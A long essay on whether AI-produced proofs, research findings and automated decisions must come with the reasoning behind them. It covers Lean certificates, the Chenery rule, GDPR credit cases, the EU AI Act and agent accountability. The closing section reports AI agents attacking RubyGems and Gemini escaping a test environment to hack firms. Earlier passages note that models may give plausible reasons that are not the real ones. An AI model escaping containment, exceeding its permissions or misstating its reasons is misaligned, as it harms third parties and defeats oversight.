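Classifiers, confessions and readable chains of thought help people find out how a model reached its output, but for some outputs people don't need to know this. A correct proof establishes its theorem whether the model found it through insight or after a million failed attempts, and readers can check it without seeing those attempts.

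### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard form in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated how someone came to think of a claim (the context of discovery) from the grounds for accepting it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is not evidence about benzene. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained, among other things, how many different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms.

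Critics of the distinction point out that how someone found a claim can affect the evidence for it. A researcher may invent a hypothesis to fit some data and then present the same data as support. This objection is serious in experimental science but has little force in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it.

People can check some outputs, called certificates, without knowing how anyone found them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The search reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer.

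### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some maps can be undone near every point but not as a whole. For example, a driver on a spiral car-park ramp who knows roughly where she is can work out her exact position from her point on the ground plan, but someone who has only that point can't tell which floor she is on. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map on the complex numbers that can be undone near every point can also be undone as a whole.

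In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a polynomial map in three dimensions for which it does happen. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

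- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Terence Tao explains the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The first part takes only arithmetic. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from the result which of the three points it came from. For the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the result is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

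The other part is to show that the map can be undone near every point. This requires the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, to be nonzero everywhere. For this map it always equals −2. This calculation is longer, but a student or a computer algebra program can do it.

Finding the map was much harder. A determinant of this kind could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 across the map's three parts, so Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map. How Fable's work led to it is an interesting question about AI, but the answer has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof-checking system, without any record of the model's reasoning.

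### What Lean checks

Most theorems can't be checked so quickly, because a general claim usually covers infinitely many cases and somebody has to follow a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, of which only 78 (21%) were counterexamples.

Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Its model had found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, so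 the writing style and the author's reputation don't affect the outcome.

People still have to check that the file contains a complete proof. A writer can leave a gap by typing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined an earlier OpenAI release for such gaps and found none in the ten main files. A computer can do most of this checking too.

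The harder job is to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote a faulty definition of "prime" that included every odd number, the formal version would be trivially true, since any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1). Lean would accept a very short proof, which would be valid but would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

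Local smoothing leaves more room for such a mistake. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply for an instant, but that its focusing over a whole period of time is much milder. A formal statement has to define the waves, the measure of focusing, the way of averaging over time and the range of cases covered. The kernel can't check whether those definitions match the original conjecture, so an expert has to compare them.

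This is still far less work than reading the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without stopping. By contrast, the formal statement of a weaker result from OpenAI's October release takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's public library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it.

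The rest of that release shows the limits of what a certificate covers. About 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. More than 200 problems had no complete Lean proof, so their solutions still needed expert readers.

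### The proof and the search

A written proof gives reasons why a theorem is true, rather than a record of how its author reasoned. Mathematicians routinely leave out the guesses and wrong turns that came first. Without the proof, "the conjecture is true" is only an assertion, so the proof, unlike the search that led to it, is part of what makes the result valid.

A proof doesn't have to show how the model reached its conclusion, as a faithful chain of thought does. A model might guess that a theorem is true for a bad reason and then construct an argument for it. If the argument is valid, the theorem is still proved. A hiring decision justified this way would be a rationalisation, and the applicant would have good cause to complain.

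OpenAI published little about its model's search, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the whole release. The missing records don't weaken any proof that passes its check, but they would help with other questions, such as how far to trust the model's next unchecked proof. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems OpenAI gave the model at about 4,000, so it produced something worth releasing on roughly one in eleven.

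A correct final answer is weak evidence that a model reasoned soundly or can write a proof. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release in March. The models had done well in competitions that ask only for a number, but when expert judges marked their full proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the available points and every other model got less than 5%.

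In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. It had no access to tools, the internet or Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August the company could release ten new results, each with a Lean certificate, using model output that would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The October release and the Riemann proof followed within a few months.

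Models became much better at writing proofs, and they learned to translate proofs into a form a computer can check. The second change matters more for oversight, because an olympiad judge can mark six proofs by hand, but nobody could have refereed 372 research papers in a week.

### Findings from AI-run research

Software can't verify an empirical finding the way a proof assistant's kernel verifies a formal proof. The evidence for the finding consists of the data and what the researchers did with them, so part of the process is also part of the justification.

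In one recent project, thousands of AI agents analysed existing data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They linked the effects of disrupting particular genes to the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms for scientists to test, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). Reichenbach's distinction applies to these proposals, because it doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from if a new experiment will test it.

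When someone presents a pattern in existing data as a finding, the failed attempts are part of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents test 20,000 links between genes and cell behaviour, none of them real, and call a result significant at the usual 5% level. They will find about 1,000 "significant" links. Every sentence in a paper that reports the best 20 may be true, and the paper may still be worthless, but a reader can see this only by learning about the other 19,980 tests. By contrast, OpenAI's model failed on most of its 4,000 mathematics problems, and those failures did not weaken the proofs that worked.

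In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah studied two open-source systems that carry out a whole research project, from hypothesis to finished paper. They tested for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into development, misusing the measure of success, and picking which results to report after seeing them. They found several, of varying severity. These were far easier to detect from the systems' logs and code than from the finished papers alone, so the researchers want journals and conferences to require the logs and code too.

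In *Raziskovalna umetna inteligenca in standardi transparentnosti* (2022), the philosopher Borut Trpin argues that AI used in research should meet a higher standard of transparency than human scientists do. People try to fit their work into existing knowledge at every stage, he writes, whereas an algorithm may only search for connections, and enough data will contain absurd ones. For example, the divorce rate in Maine once tracked American margarine consumption almost perfectly. A system might also depend on one faulty sensor, and in an entirely new field nobody would know what a normal reading looked like.

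These are good reasons to demand the data, the code and a list of every analysis. But Trpin seems to go too far in also holding that even a correct result would be only an accidental insight, not a scientific discovery, if nobody understood the process that led to it. If three laboratories repeat an experiment that an opaque system proposed and get the same effect, they have good evidence for the effect, as doctors had for lithium. The laboratories need the procedure to repeat the experiment, but not an account of the network's computation.

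For the same reason, an agent's chain of thought is a poor substitute for its log. If the agent writes that it ran a control experiment, a reviewer can check the log to see whether it did. The chain of thought may still help a reviewer who suspects that the agent chose its analysis to get a particular answer.

### When correctness is not enough

Long before language models, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check them.

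The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to follow it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. Simon proved many theorems that others could follow, then began to announce results too long for anyone to check. The Martians soon accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people had better grounds for trusting the computer.

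One reply, from the philosopher Paul Teller, is that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. Formal checking strengthens this reply. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. People then had to trust a small kernel that many had used and examined, rather than a program written for that one problem.

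Belief in the result still depends partly on machines working correctly, just as belief in a long human proof depends on referees reading carefully. Both are empirical matters, and independent checks reduce the risk of error in each. Trusting the Riemann proof is quite different from trusting Simon, because anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checker.

William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He also described how he had quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they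 thought he was leaving little for them to do, although plenty of interesting work remained. He had given them results without enough of the thinking they needed to join in. In later work he put more effort into helping others understand, and proved fewer theorems himself.

In autumn 2026 AI models did to many fields something like what Thurston thought he had done to one. The day after the October release, Aaronson observed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He reports that she found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness".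 The proof has a Lean certificate.

Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, had a similar complaint about one of OpenAI's August results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that the paper explained routine preparations at length but introduced the crucial idea deep in its fourth section, as if it were obvious. He gained no understanding from the Lean proof either.

Mathematicians disagreed about what to do. AGMAI, a group advising on AI and mathematics whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, collected more than 600 replies from the profession before publishing *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group restated the norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it, and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The Association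 for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson thought little of that objection, but he too wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a summit of 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, with experts guiding the construction of shared formal libraries. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green of Oxford told a Royal Society meeting of a possible golden age in which much of what mathematicians value was under threat.

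A checked theorem is still true if nobody understands why its proof works. How much that understanding matters depends on what people want the theorem for. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always stops can use the certificate without it, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know why it worked.

### Explanation after verification

Defenders of the AI proofs can reply that the explanation may come later, and the Jacobian counterexample supports them. Tao published his account of it a day after Alpöge's announcement, and other people had already found a geometric explanation. That explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so the same cubic arises in three ways, which is why the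 map sends three points to the same place. Tao then restricted this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional set and recovered the original formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

The explanation is incomplete. Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason why one choice of that set works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not its coefficients. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, where a better explanation might help.

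Other cases are also encouraging. Will Sawin of Princeton reviewed an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points and then took the question further himself, as he told Lee in *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. OpenAI now calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. It chose Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams for its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how long some logic problems take to solve, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped propose the hypothesis.

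Checking a result first may even make explanation easier, since nobody risks spending a year on a false theorem. But explanation doesn't always follow. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, every known proof of it still relies on a computer. Hundreds of results now need attention from a limited number of experts, who have usually earned more credit for proving something first than for explaining it afterwards. The Harvard summit addressed that problem by recommending that universities change their incentives.

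### Cryptographic weaknesses without a certificate

Mathematicians can explain these results later because the proofs are public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, concerns results that the public can't check. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They have not named any algorithm and are not publishing their methods.

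The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a published method could become an attack. In many cases, though, people can prove that they have broken a code without revealing how. A forged digital signature on a message that a stranger chose is as clear a certificate as Cole's two factors. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer whom the statement cites, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without disclosing anything else. But either demonstration would probably have revealed which algorithm was weak, and that alone could help an attacker. The companies might also have no forged signature to show if the weakness makes an attack easier but still impractical.

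The public therefore has to rely on people who have seen more. The companies have worked closely with the US government since they reported the weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency advised a move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the companies, it doesn't share the weaknesses. The agency's advice is better than the companies' word alone, but outsiders can't tell how much the agency checked for itself.

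The agency said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice the same day it called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off. A company can't find out whether its own algorithms are among the weak ones, so it has to rely on the agencies' advice when deciding how urgently to replace its encryption.

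## When must a decision come with the reasons that produced it?

The validity of some decisions depends partly on the reasons that produced them. If a public authority refuses a licence for a bad reason, it often can't make the refusal valid by thinking of a good reason later, even if refusing was right. Theorems are different, because a bad argument for a theorem doesn't make it false, and mathematicians can replace the argument with a better one at any time.

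### The Chenery rule

The best-known American rule of this kind comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company had to reorganise under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. While the SEC considered reorganisation plans, the company's managers bought preferred shares that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC accepted that they had acted honestly and openly and paid a fair price, but it made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

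The Supreme Court found that courts had set no such rule for company directors. The SEC then offered a different defence, that its experience of reorganisations justified a strict ban on trading by the managers who control them. The Court accepted that a reason like this might have justified the order. But the SEC had not relied on it at the time, and courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The Court therefore sent the case back.

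The case returned to the US Supreme Court in 1947. The SEC had, in the Court's words, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that his colleagues were approving the identical order without any new evidence. The managers had won the first case and still lost their shares, so the rule doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

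The Chenery rule protects the division of authority. Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the power to decide what was fair in a reorganisation, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would have been making the SEC's policy for it. A higher court reviewing a lower court, by contrast, upholds a correct result reached for the wrong reason, because it has the power to give the right reason itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) traces the rule to the constitutional limits on how Congress may delegate its power. The rule also has the practical benefit of making officials find their reasons before they act, rather than leaving that to their lawyers.

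Chenery requires an agency to record its reasons, but the record need not faithfully describe how anyone reached the decision. The Court said it was not asking the SEC to justify itself "in any particular manner", and American courts normally refuse to question officials about their mental processes. If an agency had a language model draft an order and adopted the reasons in the draft, a court applying Chenery would not ask whether those reasons had influenced the model.

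In 2019, though, the Supreme Court blocked a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the stated reason was contrived. The commerce secretary had said he wanted the data to help enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. The Court held that he could lawfully have added the question for a genuine reason.

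### A €10 phone contract

The leading European case on automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The agency told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data.

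Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In most cases they can also demand human intervention and contest the result. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

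The Court of Justice said the agency had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", in the words of the court's press release, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. A formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

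The judgment therefore requires an intelligible account of the actual process. A company could easily fall short by disclosing an accurate formula that the customer can't understand, or by giving a simple explanation, such as "insufficient income", that might be false. CK had particular reason to want an account that was both accurate and intelligible, because she had been refused despite a good score and could not tell which was the mistake. It seems sensible to give the customer the account and the regulator the evidence behind it. However, a customer who gets a plausible but false account may never complain to the regulator.

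### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically while it runs, so that people can later trace faults and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires developers to design the system so that the organisations using it, such as banks, can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 86 lets someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision".

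These articles were all due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 12 and 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the legislators also postponed the rules that define those systems, so lawyers can dispute how much legal effect it has before December 2027.

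An Article 12 log would show that a bank ran its model on a file at a particular time, but not why the file scored badly. Article 86 gives the applicant an account of the decision, but its wording is less exact than the Court's phrase "actually applied". A bank could describe the main elements of its decision in terms of its lending policy and say little about what the model had responded to.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

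Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

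Under the American rule, a lender must tell an applicant which factors actually counted against her, but need not explain how or why they did. If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender must tell her, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The European rule requires more explanation.

Identifying those factors is difficult when the model is opaque. One common method uses Shapley values, which came from the problem of dividing a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, and its model gives an applicant these estimates:

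| Factors present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| High debts only | 15% |
| Short job history only | 10% |
| Both (her real situation) | 30% |

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her debts and job history. Her debts add 10 points to her risk score if the calculation counts them first and 20 if it counts them second, an average of 15. Her job history adds 5 points if counted first and 15 if counted second, an average of 10. The lender would therefore name her debts as the main reason for the refusal. But she couldn't tell from this ranking that she would have got the loan if either factor had been absent.

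The averages describe a two-factor model exactly, but with hundreds of factors the software has to approximate them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object in *Justifiability and AI* that such methods rationalise one prediction and don't reveal how the model works. A related method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around one applicant's case. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so another applicant will get a different line and a different explanation. A lender that relies on these tools may sincerely report factors that were not the principal ones.

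The rules differ in what they require and in who receives it:

| Rule | Who receives it | What they receive | Must it match the actual process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenery | The reviewing court | A record of the agency's grounds | It must be the ground the agency gave at the time; courts rarely ask whether it was the real motive |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The person affected | An intelligible account | Yes |
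| AI Act, Article 12 | Those who operate or investigate the system | A record of events | Yes, but it need not show why the system gave its output |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions and an interpretable output | In general terms |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | An intelligible account | Probably, but less explicitly |
| US credit rules | The applicant | A short list of reasons | Yes, as to the main factors |

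None of them requires a complete trace of the computation, and none lets the decision-maker answer a request for reasons with an error rate.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

A low error rate resolves some complaints about opaque systems. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) agree with Krishnan that testing can show whether an opaque system is fair as well as reliable. But they list concerns about accountability, legitimacy and patients' autonomy that would remain even if the system were proven accurate. They leave open whether those concerns are sound, and note that other philosophers dispute them.

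The concerns all involve procedural justice, which is fairness in how people reach a decision rather than in the result. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 2% of applicants and its loan officers were wrong about 5%. For 100,000 applicants, the model would make 3,000 fewer mistakes. A woman it refuses may accept all this and still want to know why it refused *her*, since she can't use a 98% accuracy rate to dispute the decision.

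Part of her complaint is about accuracy. She may know that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name, but she can correct the error only if she learns that the debt counted against her. If accuracy were her whole complaint, the lender could settle it by measuring how many errors appeals correct and whether the appeals are worth the cost.

The rest of the complaint would still apply even if a system scored perfectly on that measure. On this view, an institution with power over someone's life owes them reasons that they can respond to. A court that convicted people with a statistical model might make fewer mistakes than a jury, but it would still wrong a defendant who never heard the case against him, even if he were guilty.

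Psychologists have found that people care about being heard for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought the procedure for setting a work target was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when they gave it only after the experimenter had set the target. This supports the objection as a description of what people value, but it also shows how easily an institution could make people feel fairly treated by holding a hearing that changes nothing.

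The main reply is that if the lender can provide reasons only by going back to the less accurate method, 3,000 more applicants will get a wrong decision, and they have a complaint too. Accuracy also matters in American constitutional law. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding what procedure the government owes someone have weighed what is at stake for that person, how far an extra safeguard would reduce errors, and the burden it would place on the government. I find the procedural objection strongest where people can't go elsewhere, as with a criminal court or a benefits office, and weaker for a diagnosis, which the patient can ignore. Even there, it justifies requiring only reasons a person can answer, not an account of every step.

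### Contesting an output without understanding it

Walmsley's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020) suggests that people could have the right to object to a decision without being given an explanation. Walmsley distinguishes openness about how developers made a system and what it can do, which mostly takes honesty, from transparency about its inner workings, which may be impossible. Inner transparency is also sometimes undesirable. For example, a job applicant who learns that screening software favours certain universities can type "Oxford" on a CV in invisible white text. Where transparency isn't available, Walmsley tentatively proposes that institutions let people contest outputs, since people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how it was made.

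One way to make decisions contestable is to keep a person in charge. A judge could treat a risk score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticised, as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the defendant's arguments. Walmsley acknowledges that human review is slower and can add the reviewer's own biases. He also thinks developers could build contestability into the way a system learns, so that challenges to its outputs help correct it.

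Contestability works well for some kinds of error. Users could see from Google Translate's outputs, without inspecting the network, that it was turning gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Google changed the tool to offer both masculine and feminine translations.

A refused borrower sees only the decision in her own case. Walmsley himself notes that statistics can reveal bias against a group, but that bias in a single decision is harder to detect because the institution can usually find some plausible argument to defend it. CK could say that she was able to pay €10 a month, but without knowing which data had counted against her, she couldn't say what the agency had got wrong. A useful right to contest a decision therefore requires disclosure of at least the data used, and preferably the changes that would have reversed the result, but it does not require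 disclosure of the formula.

An appeals process helps only the people who use it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people. If 20 of them appeal and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, 90 errors remain. An institution that offers appeals still has to look for mistakes that nobody reports.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think the demand for explanations is misdirected. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

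Babic and colleagues argue that opaque systems can't supply motivating reasons, meaning the reasons that actually produced a decision, and that methods such as LIME, which are meant to supply them, fail to do so. But they think people don't need those reasons. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police. Similarly, a hospital that ranks patients for kidney transplants should be able to show that each patient's place is right, given need, chances of success and equal treatment. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They want people to do the justifying, and are sceptical of automating it.

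This has an advantage over the usual demand for explanations, because a faithful explanation can describe an unfair decision. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent organ-allocation rule that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, and people would trust that rule less once they understood it.

The legal analogy is less helpful than it looks. As the Supreme Court explained in Chenery, a higher court will uphold a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave a bad reason for it. Babic and colleagues also concede in a note that evidence of a bribe would matter. A bribe is a motivating reason, and it would matter even if the judge's opinion were sound.

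Their other examples show that the actual process can affect whether a decision is justified. People distrust the red-car rule because they know it takes the car into account. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white patients. Babic and colleagues say the policy may be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's tests are missing illness in Black patients. To judge the policy, the hospital has to find out what produced the disparity.

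### A loan refused for the wrong reason

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her debt repayments take 45% of her income, above its guideline of 40%. The figure is correct and the guideline is prudent, but the model lowered her score because of her postcode, which it had learned to use as a stand-in for ethnicity. A language model writing the refusal letter could easily give a sound reason like this in place of the real one, since the reasons such models write are often not the ones that produced their answers.

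If the bank refuses everyone above 40%, the stated reason is enough to justify refusing her, because she would have been turned down whatever her postcode. The model's use of postcodes may still harm other applicants, so the bank ought to fix the model, but it doesn't owe her the loan.

The case changes if the guideline is flexible. In this invented example, two districts each have 1,000 applicants whose repayments are above 40% of income and who are otherwise alike.

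| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| District A (mostly an ethnic minority) | 800 | 200 |
| District B (mostly the majority) | 300 | 700 |

The bank gives each of the 800 refused applicants in District A a true and sensible reason, so anyone who reads the letters one at a time will find nothing wrong. Yet about 500 of these people would have got loans if the bank had treated their district like the other one. The stated reason would justify refusing any one of them, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused them while lending to equally indebted people in the other district.

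Babic and colleagues could answer that they ask institutions to justify the whole pattern of benefits and harms, and that this pattern cannot be justified. They would be right, so an auditor could expose the bank by comparing districts, without examining the model. But the applicant has only her own letter and cannot make that comparison. The bank may not have the figures either, because American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about ethnicity, except for mortgages and certain other loans, and have to estimate it. The most direct check is to run her application again with a different postcode, which tests whether the postcode affected the decision.

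Normative reasons are therefore enough to decide whether a refusal was permissible in itself, but not whether the bank treated this applicant as it would have treated someone else. That depends on what caused the refusal, which a good justification can hide. American and European credit rules both reflect this. The bank's letter would break the American rule if the postcode was a principal factor and the letter omitted it, and a European customer could object that the bank's explanation did not describe the procedure "actually applied".

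### Accountability for AI agents

If a bank misstates its reasons, a regulator can investigate it and a customer can sue it. With AI agents, there is the further problem of how to hold anyone responsible for something a machine did on its own initiative. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that increasingly capable agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and propose designing agents to obey the law. In November 2026, O'Keefe and Winter described the summer as the time when AI "turned guilty". Besides the intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face, they cite two other incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. They use these incidents to support the argument, mentioned earlier, that nobody can hold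 a system to account if it can't be monitored.

The argument has force because much of the law depends on what someone knew or intended. Taking another person's coat is theft if you meant to keep it, but not if you thought it was yours. An essay in Just Security explains that criminal cases against the makers of an AI system usually require proof that they acted knowingly or meant to further a crime. If the system caused the harm autonomously, there may be nobody to punish. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) raised the same problem years before today's agents existed.

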